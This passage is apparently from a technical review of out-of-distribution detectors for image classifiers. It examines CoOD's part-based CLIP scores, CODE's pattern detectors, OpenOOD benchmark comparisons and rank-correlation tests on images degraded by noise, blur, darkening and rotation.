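where $z$ is the vector of the image and $t_y$ the vector of the text for class $y$. Cosines can't exceed 1, so the probabilities are nearly equal. With 1,000 classes, an image that has a cosine of 0.30 with its best text and 0.20 with all the others gets an MCM score of 0.111%. If its best cosine is 0.25, it gets 0.105%. As with MSP, only the order of the scores matters.

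MCM represents the whole image as one vector. Liu and colleagues argue that this obscures small differences, such as the texture that distinguishes a bucket from a basket. Scoring every small patch would preserve such details but also pick up noise and background. They chose parts as a compromise between whole images and patches.

### From a list of names to pictures of parts

CoOD starts with a vocabulary of object parts. To build it, Liu and colleagues prompted ChatGPT-4o to list the visible parts of each class, preferably four to six, in words a non-expert would use. The prompt excludes parts too small to see and words such as "left" or "small", which CLIP handles badly. For example, a goldfinch has a beak, head, wings and tail, and a teapot has a body, spout, handle and lid. Objects that are hard to divide into parts are given fewer parts or those of a similar object, so chain mail can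 use the parts of a garment.

Liu and colleagues call the vocabulary's error rate negligible, but the published list contains some clear mistakes. The ImageNet class "amphibian" is an amphibious vehicle, but the list gives it a head, a body and limbs. "Beach wagon" is an estate car, but its listed parts are the bed, wheels and handle of a hand cart. "Brass" is a memorial plaque, but its listed parts include the valves and mouthpiece of a trumpet. Such mistakes may do little harm to the average result, since FPR95 rose by only 0.6 points on a set of 54 ImageNet classes when Liu and colleagues deliberately asked for rare or spurious parts in every class. But such a small rise also makes it unclear how much the correct parts contribute.

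For each class under consideration, CoOD then produces one picture per part:

1. It computes a heatmap of the regions that match the class name and zooms in on them.
2. It computes a heatmap for each part name and makes the parts compete for every location, with the background as an additional competitor.
3. It keeps one part sharp and blurs everything else.
4. It runs the blurred picture through CLIP's image network, which normally gathers information from all patches into one summary vector. CoOD adds the average of the part's own patches as a starting point for the summary, so that the result describes the part more than the scene.

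The vector of part $p$ should then be close to the text for that part. The Component Shift Score (CSS) averages these matches over the parts $\mathcal{P}_y$ of a class and multiplies by the class probability:

$$\text{CSS}(x) = \max_y \; P(y \mid x)\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}_y|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}_y} P(p \mid x_{yp})$$

where $x_{yp}$ is the picture with only that part in focus. The structure closely resembles CODE's score, with the best class in place of a sum over classes. CODE's detectors learn what a sparrow's head looks like from photographs of sparrows, whereas CSS relies on CLIP's understanding of the words.

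This is puzzling for birds, because the published part names for CUB are the same for every species: head, body, wing and legs. A species missing from the list has all four parts too, so the part names alone can't distinguish it from the listed species. Liu and colleagues' notation gives each part's text a class index, which suggests that the text combines the part with the name of the species. CSS would then check, for example, whether a wing looks like an indigo bunting's. In one of their examples, other detectors mistook a blue grosbeak for an indigo bunting, but CSS detected it from the orange feathers on its wing.

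### Familiar parts, wrongly assembled

CSS can find the rim, body, base and handle of a cup even when the handle is on the inside. CODE probably would too, since its score ignores where each part is, as do PIP-Net's presence scores. Adding more detectors of this kind doesn't help, because none of them records where its part is relative to the others.

Moving a part may still change the responses a little, because a handle inside a cup has different surroundings from one on the outside and may get a different vector. But that would be a side effect of the network that a developer can't count on.

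CoOD's Compositional Consistency Score (CCS) tests the arrangement directly by comparing the image with training images:

1. For each part, select the four patches whose vectors are closest to that of the part.
2. Pair these patches with patches of a training image so that the total similarity of the pairs is as high as possible.
3. Find the geometric transformation that best moves the patches of the new image onto their partners. It may shift, rotate, stretch, shear or flip the picture.
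4. Repeat this for a small set of varied training images and keep the one with the smallest remaining distances.

The score averages the similarity of the pairs, with less weight for pairs that remain far apart:

$$\text{CCS}(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{K}} e^{-\lVert M(e_i) - e_j\rVert^2}\,\cos(z_i, z_j)$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of pairs, $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the positions of the two patches, and $M$ is the transformation.

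This can detect parts that are out of order, as a one-dimensional example shows. In a training image, a lamp has its base at height 0, its stem at 1 and its shade at 2, and all matched patches have a similarity of 0.8. A new lamp with the same arrangement scores 0.8, and an upside-down lamp does too, since the transformation can flip it back. If the base and the stem trade places, no stretching or flipping restores the order. The best fit leaves distances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the score falls to 0.51.

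CoOD deliberately tolerates flips and rotations because an object seen from an unusual angle is still ID. Animals bend in ways that one such transformation can't undo, so CoOD relies on training images that show different poses. It keeps 1% of the training set for this purpose. On 54 ImageNet classes, keeping ten times as many images raised the AUROC by only 0.2 points.

The final score is CSS + $\alpha$ CCS. Liu and colleagues choose $\alpha$ on validation data, or on ID images that they rotate and blur to imitate OOD ones. The exact choice made little difference, but 0.5 worked best for mixed objects and 0.2 for birds, whose parts are all arranged in much the same way.

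The formulas leave out some details needed to rebuild CoOD. CSS includes a class probability that is close to 0.1% for 1,000 classes, while CCS can approach 1, so CCS would far outweigh CSS unless the code rescales one of them. If the heatmaps run from 0 to 1 and a class has four parts, the competition between parts also limits each part to about 0.40 at any location, but CCS only uses locations above 0.5.

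### Do more parts make a better detector?

Liu and colleagues support the use of parts with a short calculation. Suppose a detector finds each part of a class in a share $\psi^{\text{in}}$ of ID images and a smaller share $\psi^{\text{out}}$ of OOD images, and that the parts are independent. The number of parts found then follows a binomial distribution. With a normal approximation, the share of OOD images accepted at a true positive rate of $\lambda$ is

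$$\text{FPR}_\lambda = \Phi\left(\frac{q_\lambda\,\sigma_{\text{ID}} - (\mu_{\text{ID}} - \mu_{\text{OOD}})}{\sigma_{\text{OOD}}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the number of parts found, $\Phi$ is the cumulative function of the standard normal distribution, and $q_\lambda$ is the value below which a share $\lambda$ of that distribution lies (about 1.64 for 95%). The gap between the two means grows in proportion to the number of parts, but the standard deviations grow only with its square root. More parts should therefore always reduce the error.

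The table gives the result for parts present in 90% of ID and 40% of OOD images. It also gives the exact binomial result and the FPR95 that Liu and colleagues measured on CUB. All values are percentages.

| Parts per class | Formula | Exact binomial | Measured on CUB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49 | 100 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 33 | 64 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 22 | 35 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 52 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 19.0 |
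| 12 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 21.3 |

The 90% and 40% are invented, so the last column can be compared with the other two only by trend. The formula predicts a steady fall to almost zero, but the measured rate improves slightly up to four parts and then gets worse.

The normal approximation explains only a small part of this. A count of four parts can take only five values. Requiring three of the four would accept 94.8% of ID images, just short of 95%, so the threshold has to drop to two. At that threshold, the detector accepts 52% of OOD images. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this effect in an appendix, where they note that adding a part raises the error if the threshold stays the same and lowers it if the threshold moves up. With 12 parts, the exact error is only 1.5%, far below the error with four.

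Dependence between the parts matters more. If a bird is blurred or far away, all its parts become hard to find at once. If the scores for any two parts have a correlation of 0.3 in both ID and OOD images, the formula gives an error of 32% for four parts and 24% for 12, and the error never falls below about 20% however many parts there are. Liu and colleagues argue for blurring everything except the part being scored, because a shared background also makes the part scores correlated.

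Correlation can explain why the improvement stops, but the measured error rises, probably because the additional parts are less informative than the first ones. Suppose eight parts are added to the original four, and the detector finds each new part in 60% of ID and 50% of OOD images. Even if all the parts are independent, the error increases from 15% to 43%, because the average weights weak and strong parts equally. Liu and colleagues state that an additional part helps as long as it is more common in ID images. The new parts in this example meet that condition but still increase the error, so the claim only holds if new parts are about as informative as the old ones. This fits their explanation for the rise on CUB, which is that CLIP can't represent very small parts well and 12 parts of a bird include many small ones. CODE also gained little from increasing the number of detectors per class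 from four to six.

In the first row of the table, where CoOD used no parts, its error on CUB was 73.0%, the same as MCM's. Using a single part reduced the error to 18.7%, and adding three more reduced it only to 15.8%. According to the published list, the single part was "body", which covers most of the bird. Nearly all of the improvement came with this one part, so it can't be due to comparing several parts. Zooming in, blurring the background and comparing the bird with training images are more likely reasons.

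### Where the improvement comes from

Liu and colleagues also tested a fast variant, CoOD-F. It uses the same part names but compares them all with the vector of the whole image, without localising any part or testing the arrangement. The table compares it with MCM and the full method on plain CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image network.

| Test | Measure | MCM | CoOD-F | CoOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
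| ImageNet against scenes, nature and textures | FPR95 (%) | 37.6 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| CUB, known against unknown species | FPR95 (%) | 73.0 | 31.7 | 22.7 |
| Generated objects with a misplaced part | AUROC (%) | 54.5 | 81.1 | 94.2 |
| Regrouped ImageNet classes | AUROC (%) | 68.8 | 64.6 | 75.4 |
| Speed | images per second | 89 | 85 | 1.5 |

On ImageNet, CoOD and its fast variant both halved MCM's error. The fast variant was slightly ahead at this threshold, but the full method had the better AUROC (96.2% compared with 95.4%). So most of the gain on ImageNet comes from the additional words. On CUB, the fast variant achieved 41 of the 50 points by which CoOD improved on MCM. The 22.7% for CUB is higher than the 15.8% in the previous table, perhaps because the two experiments used different part names.

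The formula for the fast variant helps to explain this. For each class, it computes the share of a softmax over part names that goes to that class's parts. This softmax has to include the parts of other classes, since the shares would otherwise always add up to 1 and contain no information. CoOD-F therefore checks whether the whole image fits the part names of its class better than those of other classes, which doesn't require locating any part. A picture of a forest might be closest to "greenhouse" among the 1,000 class names, yet fit "glazing", "benches" and "vent" poorly.

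Localisation helps more when the OOD images resemble the ID ones. On NINCO, a collection of near-OOD images for ImageNet, the FPR95 was 79.6% for MCM, 75.6% for the fast variant and 65.8% for the full method. On the 54 ImageNet classes with clearly separable parts, it was about 14% with either CSS or CCS alone and 9.7% with both.

Liu and colleagues also built a vocabulary by clustering image regions instead of getting part names from a language model. This is closer to what CODE does. With this vocabulary, FPR95 rose by 1.8 points on the 54 ImageNet classes and by 9.5 points on CUB, where the error would still be less than half of MCM's.

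Several other CLIP-based detectors instead use additional words to list objects outside the known classes. Three of them reached an FPR95 of 22% to 26% on ImageNet but only 73% to 84% on CUB, no better than MCM. It is much harder to name things that closely resemble an indigo bunting than things that aren't household objects or animals. Liu and colleagues point out that such invented outliers can fall among the ID classes in CLIP's feature space and push the score in the wrong direction. When they combined outlier names with CoOD, the error fell further, to 11.8% on ImageNet and 18.4% on CUB.

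MCM isn't always the strongest baseline. In one test with 104 classes, the ID images showed household objects from odd angles and against cluttered backgrounds. MaxLogit's FPR95 was 26.0%, close to CoOD's 23.9%, while MCM's was 40.0%.

### Testing the arrangement

The two tests of compositional OOD inputs have different weaknesses. For the first, Liu and colleagues used an image generator to produce objects with one part in an impossible position, such as a handle inside a cup. They generated the matching ID images with the same random seed and a prompt for the normal position, and they removed images in which the part itself looked different. This rules out the most obvious confound, that a detector is only separating generated images from photographs.

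CoOD reached an AUROC of 94.2% on these images, while MCM was close to chance at 54.5%. CLIP's vector for the whole image evidently contains little information about whether the handle is in the right place. However, the fast variant reached 81.1% without testing the arrangement, and ViM, which measures unusual features, reached 76.3%. An impossible position must therefore change something besides the arrangement. For example, a handle inside a cup is partly hidden, and the generator may draw it less convincingly. The 13-point difference between the fast variant and CoOD is a fairer estimate of what the arrangement test adds than the gap between MCM and CoOD, though it also includes the effect of localising the parts.

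The second test uses real photographs of classes with similar parts. Liu and colleagues formed groups such as tandem, tricycle, unicycle and mountain bike, and treated each class in turn as ID and the rest of its group as OOD. CoOD's AUROC was 75.4%, compared with 68.8% for MCM and 64.6% for the fast variant. At the usual threshold, CoOD accepted two thirds of the OOD images as ID. In some groups, the differences between classes have little to do with how their parts are arranged. Warplanes and airliners have their wings in the same place, and many people would find it hard to distinguish a cup from a coffee mug. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this test mixes arrangement with other differences.

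The full method is also slow, processing at most 1.5 images per second on a high-end graphics card, compared with 89 for MCM, so it can't keep up with live video. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the heatmaps and patch matching, and expect a dedicated segmentation network to be faster. Until then, CoOD is better suited to checking stored images, or to rechecking images that a faster detector flags as uncertain.

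Liu and colleagues didn't include CODE in their comparison, and the published results don't show whether CODE or CoOD performs better. CODE works on a classifier trained for the task and CoOD on CLIP, so a difference in their scores could reflect the difference between the networks. The generated images would still make a good test for CODE. A developer could generate normal and impossible versions of the objects that a classifier was trained to recognize and run CODE on both. If the scores hardly differ, CODE needs an additional check of how an object's parts are arranged, and its pattern locations already provide the input for one.

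## Detection results against the baselines on other datasets

Xu-Darme and colleagues tested CODE on OpenOOD, a public benchmark that gives every detector the same kind of classifier and the same images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022, *OpenOOD*) built it because researchers often reported results only on datasets where their own methods did well, and prepared the images in different ways. CODE did slightly worse than MSP on average, with large differences between datasets.

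### How OpenOOD tests a detector

OpenOOD assigns one network to each ID dataset. It uses ResNet-50 for ImageNet, ResNet-18 for small colour images, and LeNet, a small early network, for the handwritten digits of MNIST. A post-hoc detector does not change this network. The table lists the datasets in the version of OpenOOD that CODE used.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | letters, clothing | textures, scenes, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet |
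| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | digits, clothing, textures, scenes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | digits, clothing, textures, scenes |
| ImageNet | Species, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O, OpenImage-O | textures, digits, house numbers |

The near-OOD average is the plain mean over the four rows, so a quarter of it depends on telling digits from letters and clothing.

OpenOOD also has four open-set tests, which split a single dataset by class. In one, a classifier learns six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the detector has to flag images of the other four. The other tests use six of MNIST's ten digits, 50 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes and 20 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 as the known classes. Known and unknown images come from the same collection, so a detector can't succeed by relying on differences in image style. The drawback is that the classifier has to be trained on unusually few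 classes.

Xu-Darme and colleagues took the baseline scores from Yang and colleagues instead of rerunning the detectors. For baselines with a setting to tune, Yang and colleagues tried five common values and kept the one with the best AUROC on a validation set. For ImageNet, the OOD part of that set came from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the near-OOD test datasets. This may have helped KNN, ViM and ReAct a little, but not MSP, which has nothing to tune.

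### Is CODE on a par with the baselines?

The table gives the average AUROC in percent for CODE with four detectors per class and for five of the baselines.

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Open-set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CODE | 80.0 | 86.8 | 75.1 |
| MSP | 81.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |
| MaxLogit | 83.3 | 89.7 | 85.3 |
| Energy | 80.7 | 87.1 | 85.3 |
| ViM | 84.4 | 93.1 | 81.1 |
| KNN | 86.9 | 92.4 | 85.5 |

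CODE trails MSP in all three columns, although MSP needs no training and no extra storage. Xu-Darme and colleagues consider CODE on a par with existing methods and place it in the top eight of 14 detectors on near-OOD, the top nine on far-OOD and the top ten on open-set tests. By their own averages, it ranks tenth on far-OOD, 0.3 points behind the energy score. This error is minor, but a place in the top ten of 14 is a weak form of parity, especially since the 14 include detectors such as Gram, which averages 64.1% on near-OOD.

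CODE can fairly be called comparable to MSP and the energy score on near-OOD and far-OOD datasets. The gaps are between 0.3 and 1.9 points, and Yang and colleagues ran each baseline only once because they lacked computing power. CODE is not comparable to KNN, which leads by 6.9 points on near-OOD datasets and 5.6 on far-OOD datasets, or to MSP on the open-set tests, where CODE is 8.8 points behind.

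Some of the baseline scores are doubtful. MaxLogit and the energy score usually come out almost equal, but on CIFAR-100's near-OOD datasets Yang and colleagues measured 81.0% for MaxLogit and 71.3% for energy. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test for OpenOOD v1.5, averaging over three training runs, both scored about 81%. With that figure, the energy score's near-OOD average in the table would be about 83% instead of 80.7%, which would put it ahead of MSP. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD datasets, the Mahalanobis score (MDS) rose from 66.5% in the first test to 84.2% in the second. Neither correction would change CODE's rank on near-OOD, but exact positions in this ranking don't mean much.

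Xu-Darme and colleagues didn't publish FPR95 for CODE, although Yang and colleagues had released it for the baselines. AUROC and FPR95 can differ widely, as they did in the energy score's original tests, so AUROC alone doesn't show whether CODE is better or worse than MSP at a practical threshold.

### Gains on ImageNet, losses on digits

CODE beats MSP on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet's near-OOD datasets. On the latter, it scores 76.6%, compared with 69.3% for MSP, and only KNN, ViM and ReAct score higher among the 12 baselines with OpenOOD results. The ImageNet result is the most encouraging in the comparison, since ImageNet has the largest images and the most varied classes of the four datasets.

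If CODE averages 80.0% over four ID datasets and scores 76.6% on one of them, its average over the other three is 81.1%, compared with 86.2% for MSP. Since CODE is ahead on CIFAR-10, it must trail MSP by more than seven points on average on MNIST and CIFAR-100. Low resolution can't be the whole reason, because CIFAR-10 images are as small as CIFAR-100 images. On MNIST, CODE plausibly does worse because the "parts" of a digit are strokes and curves, which letters also have.

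CODE's far-OOD result on ImageNet is harder to explain. Its AUROC is 84.4%, lower than all 12 OpenOOD baselines, including MSP at 86.2%, while ViM reaches 98.4%. The far-OOD images are digits, house numbers and textures, which a detector that looks for parts of animals and tools should reject easily. Some textures may resemble fur or fabric closely enough to trigger a pattern, but digits shouldn't. Another possible cause is CODE's sensitivity to the length of the feature vectors. Separate scores for digits, house numbers and textures would help narrow down the cause.

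The open-set result is less surprising, because if a classifier learns "automobile" but not "truck", a truck still has most of the parts that the automobile detectors respond to. The classifier's uncertainty can still show that the truck is out of distribution, but CODE's class weights evidently don't capture enough of that uncertainty to match MSP. Yang and colleagues also observed that detectors that do well on open-set tests usually do well on near-OOD datasets, since both consist of new classes with little change in style. CODE's ranks, tenth and eighth, loosely fit this pattern.

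### Birds, cars and mixed pictures

The January 2023 preprint tested pattern detectors on larger photographs, using a ResNet-50 trained separately on each of three collections. The table compares three baselines with whichever of the four pattern-detector versions did best on each pair. Picking the best version after the test favours the pattern detectors. All values are AUROC in percent.

| ID dataset | OOD dataset | MSP | Energy | FNRD | Best pattern detector |
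| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caltech-101 | CUB-200 | 87.2 | 83.0 | 46.8 | 72.7 (4 per class) |
| Caltech-101 | Stanford Cars | 85.3 | 84.0 | 70.1 | 67.1 (4 per class) |
| CUB-200 | Caltech-101 | 96.1 | 94.0 | 72.1 | 93.7 (6 vanilla) |
| CUB-200 | Stanford Cars | 98.8 | 97.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 (6 vanilla) |
| Stanford Cars | Caltech-101 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 45.5 | 98.4 (6 vanilla) |
| Stanford Cars | CUB-200 | 97.6 | 99.6 | 51.8 | 99.8 (6 vanilla) |

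When the training set contains only birds or only cars, six vanilla detectors beat MSP on three of the four pairs. The energy score is within half a point of the detectors on three pairs, so they have no clear advantage over simple scores in general. The tests are also easy because a car and a bird share almost no parts.

CODE's class-based predecessor did worse than MSP on all six pairs, with both four and six detectors. It lacked CODE's weighting by class probabilities, so CODE might have done better.

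On the mixed collection, Caltech-101, the gap is too large to be due to chance. The preprint also reports FPR80, the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 80% of ID images. With birds as the OOD images, FPR80 was 22% for MSP and 50% with four detectors per class. With cars as the OOD images, it was 96% with six vanilla detectors.

Xu-Darme and colleagues give two reasons why CODE did worse on Caltech-101 than on the uniform collections. First, Caltech-101 has 101 kinds of object, so it covers a wide area of the feature space and leaves less room outside it. MSP and the energy score also did worse on this dataset. Second, Caltech-101 already contains birds and cars of similar size, so a bird from CUB-200 can get a bird label from the Caltech classifier and match the patterns of that class. The benchmark counts this as a mistake, although CODE would be right to report that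 the usual parts of a bird are there.

Overlap doesn't explain why MSP performed so much better on the same images. Differences unrelated to novelty may have helped it. For instance, if the Caltech pictures show their objects in standard views, the classifier will be very confident about them and less confident about a bird photographed in the wild. Xu-Darme and colleagues propose testing the effect of overlap directly by retraining the classifier without the bird and car classes and checking whether separation improves, but they had not done this when they published the preprint. Results on CIFAR-100, another mixed collection, were similar to those on Caltech-101, which suggests that overlap isn't the only problem.

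One comparison in the preprint supports the decision to avoid OOD images during tuning. FSSD, which uses OOD images to weight the network's layers, separated Caltech-101 from CUB-200 with an AUROC of 95.0% when those images showed birds and 28.6% when they showed cars. Four class-based pattern detectors scored 72.7% without using either set, so they would be safer for a developer who doesn't know what kind of OOD images to expect.

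### Test sets that contain familiar objects

Like Caltech-101, other OOD benchmarks can contain images of in-distribution classes. Before using the 10,000 test images of Tiny ImageNet, Yang and colleagues removed 1,207 that belonged to CIFAR-10 classes and 2,502 that overlapped with CIFAR-100. About a quarter of the original images were therefore not OOD for a CIFAR-100 detector.

The effect on AUROC is easy to estimate. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of the OOD images really shows known classes and gets the same scores as ordinary ID images. A detector cannot separate those images from ID ones, so half of the pairs that include them come out right:

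$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-\epsilon)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} + \frac{\epsilon}{2}$$

With a quarter of the images contaminated, a perfect detector would score 87.5%. Its FPR95 would be about 24% instead of zero, since it would rightly accept 95% of the familiar images. Contamination also shrinks the differences between detectors and raises the score of any detector that rejects familiar objects because they look slightly unusual.

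A flawed dataset can also make a test too easy. Zhang and colleagues leave out two older datasets of resized images because the resizing created visible artefacts. A detector can score highly on these images by recognising the artefacts, whatever the objects are.

Cleaning is more laborious for ImageNet because it has 1,000 classes, so OpenOOD v1.5 includes NINCO, a set of 5,879 images that its creators selected by hand. The second near-OOD dataset in v1.5, SSB-hard, has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The SSB-hard images therefore come from the same source as the ID images and differ mainly in what they show.

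### A new benchmark reverses the ranking

OpenOOD v1.5 appeared in June 2023. It added NINCO and SSB-hard, moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O from the near-OOD group for ImageNet to the far-OOD group, and dropped the datasets of digits and house numbers. Both versions use a ResNet-50, and the table shows how much the near-OOD AUROC changed.

| Detector | OpenOOD v1 | OpenOOD v1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
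| MSP | 69.3 | 76.0 |
| MaxLogit | 73.6 | 76.5 |
| Energy | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| ReAct | 79.3 | 77.4 |
| ViM | 79.9 | 72.1 |
| KNN | 80.8 | 71.1 |
| CODE | 76.6 | not tested |

KNN was 11.5 points ahead of MSP in the first version but 4.9 points behind in v1.5. Of the 11 other detectors that appear in both versions and in the CODE comparison, nine beat MSP in the first version but only three do in v1.5. This is probably because the old near-OOD datasets still looked different from ImageNet, which helped detectors that measure unusual features. When the images come from the same source, the features of unfamiliar objects are less unusual.

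CODE's lead of 7.3 points over MSP on ImageNet was measured on the older datasets. ViM and KNN had even larger leads there, and both lost them on the newer ones. Like them, CODE works on features, and many of the 980 categories in SSB-hard probably share parts with ImageNet classes, so its lead may well disappear too. But ReAct kept a small lead, and nobody can work out CODE's score on the newer datasets from its score on the older ones.

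Among the post-hoc detectors in v1.5, ASH does best on ImageNet, with 78.2% on near-OOD and 95.7% on far-OOD. It removes most of the activations in a late layer and adjusts the rest. On CIFAR-10's near-OOD datasets, it gets only 75.3%, while KNN leads with 90.6%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single method is best everywhere. ASH and ReAct also do much worse on vision transformers than on a ResNet-50, even though the transformers they tested classify ImageNet about five points more accurately.

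Training the classifier differently can help more than changing the detector. AugMix, a training method that mixes distorted copies of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet to 82.2%, the best result Zhang and colleagues obtained. This is only an option for companies willing to train a new classifier, which could use AugMix and then attach a detector. Methods that build OOD detection into training beat post-hoc detectors on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, which gives some support to CODE's post-hoc approach for large classifiers.

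Version 1.5 also has a "full-spectrum" test, which adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of known classes to the ID images. On this test, MSP's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other detectors lost more than ten points. The test would probably be hard for CODE, because CODE is designed to give damaged images lower scores.

Researchers still used OpenOOD's protocols to test new detectors in 2026, but they have made competing claims about which detector ranks first. Near-OOD detection on ImageNet remains difficult, even for CoOD, which accepted about two thirds of NINCO's images as in-distribution.

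### Large pretrained models

Zhang and colleagues compared a standard ImageNet classifier with CLIP and DINOv2, two models trained on much larger datasets. All three had the same transformer design. DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels, needed an extra linear layer trained on ImageNet.

CLIP was much better than the standard classifier on far-OOD datasets, but the near-OOD results were mixed. The classifier built on DINOv2 was better at detection in every test and also more accurate on the ID classes, so better features may help where better scoring formulas have brought only small gains. However, as in other tests of CLIP, many of the "unknown" objects may have been in CLIP's training data and only left off the list of classes.

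CODE could in principle use such features. DINOv2 computes a vector for each image patch, and CODE could compare its pattern detectors with those vectors as it does with the cells of a feature map. Xu-Darme and colleagues listed vision transformers as future work in the preprint.

### No independent rerun of CODE

Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of CODE. It isn't among the roughly 40 methods in OpenOOD v1.5, but that doesn't indicate poor performance, because Zhang and colleagues gave priority to methods with public code from leading machine-learning conferences and journals, and CODE appeared at a workshop on computer safety.

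All of CODE's scores therefore come from its designers, who had no reason to understate them, so the reported averages below MSP's are fairly believable. The lead on ImageNet's near-OOD datasets most needs confirmation. Checking it would take little compute, because the ResNet-50 is public and only the pattern detectors need training. A rerun on NINCO and SSB-hard should report FPR95, use several random initialisations, and score CODE and MSP on the same network so that neither depends on copied figures.

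## How the scores respond to gradual image damage

Cross-dataset tests don't measure how far the OOD images are from the training data. Xu-Darme and colleagues noticed that on CIFAR-100 most detectors did better on the datasets labelled "near" in OpenOOD than on those labelled "far". MSP, for example, had an AUROC of 80.1% on the near datasets and 77.6% on the far ones. An earlier proposal estimated this distance with a generative model and a group of classifiers, but it requires training several more networks.

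CODE's designers instead made OOD images by damaging ID ones. Nobody knows how far a motorcycle is from a set of birds, but anyone who adds noise to a photograph knows how much they added. If more damage means a greater distance from the training data, a detector's average trust score should fall as the damage grows. The test uses four kinds of damage:

- Noise: random values added to every pixel. At the maximum ratio of 1, their standard deviation equals the full range of values in the image.
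- Blur: each pixel becomes a weighted average of the 3 by 3 pixels around it. The standard deviation of the weights goes from 0 to 10.
- Darkening: a blend with a black image, until only 10% of the original brightness remains.
- Rotation: from 0° to 180°, and then from 180° on to 360°. These count as two separate tests.

### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation coefficient measures whether two lists of numbers have the same order. It replaces each number with its rank and compares the ranks. For $n$ pairs without ties,

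$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$. The coefficient is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here is an invented example with five damage levels.

| Damage level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean trust score | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Rank of the damage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
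| Rank of the score | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Squared difference | 16 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 38, so $r_s = 1 - 228/120 = -0.9$. The score falls steadily except for one small rise between levels 1 and 2.

In the preprint, Xu-Darme and colleagues explain that they use ranks because detectors produce numbers on different scales, so a steeper fall doesn't make one detector better than another. The average slope could also hide the absence of any consistent trend. They decided against AUROC because slightly damaged images have almost the same scores as undamaged ones. They acknowledge that no general level of damage makes an image OOD, and they set the maximum levels by eye.

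### CODE comes first, with help from noise and rotation

The table shows the coefficients averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their signs are adjusted so that 1 always means the score falls steadily as damage increases.

| Detector | Noise | Blur | Darkening | Rotation (two tests) | All five tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CODE | 0.83 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| ViM | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
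| KNN | 0.46 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Energy | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| MSP | −0.27 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| FNRD | 1.00 | −0.07 | −0.29 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

CODE has the highest average of the 14 detectors, but among these six it is best only on darkening, where it ties with KNN. Its lead over MSP comes entirely from noise. Without the noise tests, MSP would average 0.75 and CODE 0.73. Its lead over ViM comes from rotation, which supplies two of the five tests. If rotation counted once, CODE would lead 0.80 to 0.78, and without rotation ViM would be ahead. The ranking also depends on the dataset, with CODE clearly first on ImageNet, DICE slightly ahead on CIFAR-10, and ViM slightly ahead on CIFAR-100.

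The noise result on ImageNet still favours CODE. As the noise increased, MSP (coefficient +0.71), MaxLogit (+0.65) and the energy score (+0.63) tended to rise, while CODE (−0.85), KNN (−0.99) and ViM (−1.0) fell. CODE's formula provides a plausible explanation. If noise makes the classifier more confident in some class, CODE gives more weight to that class's detectors, but the score only rises if those detectors also find their patterns. The preprint suggests that averaging also helps, because individual motorbike detectors reacted unevenly to noise but their average was more stable.

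FNRD handles noise well but handles blur and darkening badly, because they weaken activations and so keep them inside its recorded ranges. On CIFAR-10, the coefficient for blur was +0.58, and FNRD's trust score almost always rose as the images got darker. On ImageNet, however, FNRD responded correctly to both kinds of damage, so this explanation can't cover every network. The trust score of MDS, the Mahalanobis detector, rose with blur on all three datasets, most steadily on ImageNet (+0.98). That would fit Müller and Hein's finding that MDS scores short feature vectors as familiar, if blur shortens the vectors.

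Xu-Darme and colleagues also point out that KNN, ViM and ReAct, the three best detectors on near-OOD datasets, do well on damaged images. Across all 14 detectors, the rank correlation between the near-OOD averages and the damage averages is about 0.67. CODE moves the most, from eighth on near-OOD datasets to first on damaged images, so a good result on damaged images is only a rough guide to how well a detector finds new objects.

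### Why turning an image further can raise its score

When images were rotated from 0° to 180°, every detector's average trust score had local peaks, at intervals of 45° on CIFAR-10, 90° on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and 180° on MNIST. Xu-Darme and colleagues had expected the scores to fall steadily. They suggest that the networks are partly insensitive to rotations by certain angles. The preprint has a similar case, in which a pattern detector trained on Stanford Cars responded more strongly to upside-down cars than to cars rotated by slightly smaller angles.

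Some of the peaks may come from the way computers rotate images. A quarter turn of a square image only moves the pixels. Other angles require interpolation between pixels and usually leave empty corners, so an image turned by 80° can contain more artefacts than one turned by 90°. This would explain peaks every 90°, but not the additional ones on CIFAR-10. The shapes of the digits could also explain peaks on MNIST, since 0 and 8 look much the same upside down and a 6 becomes a 9.

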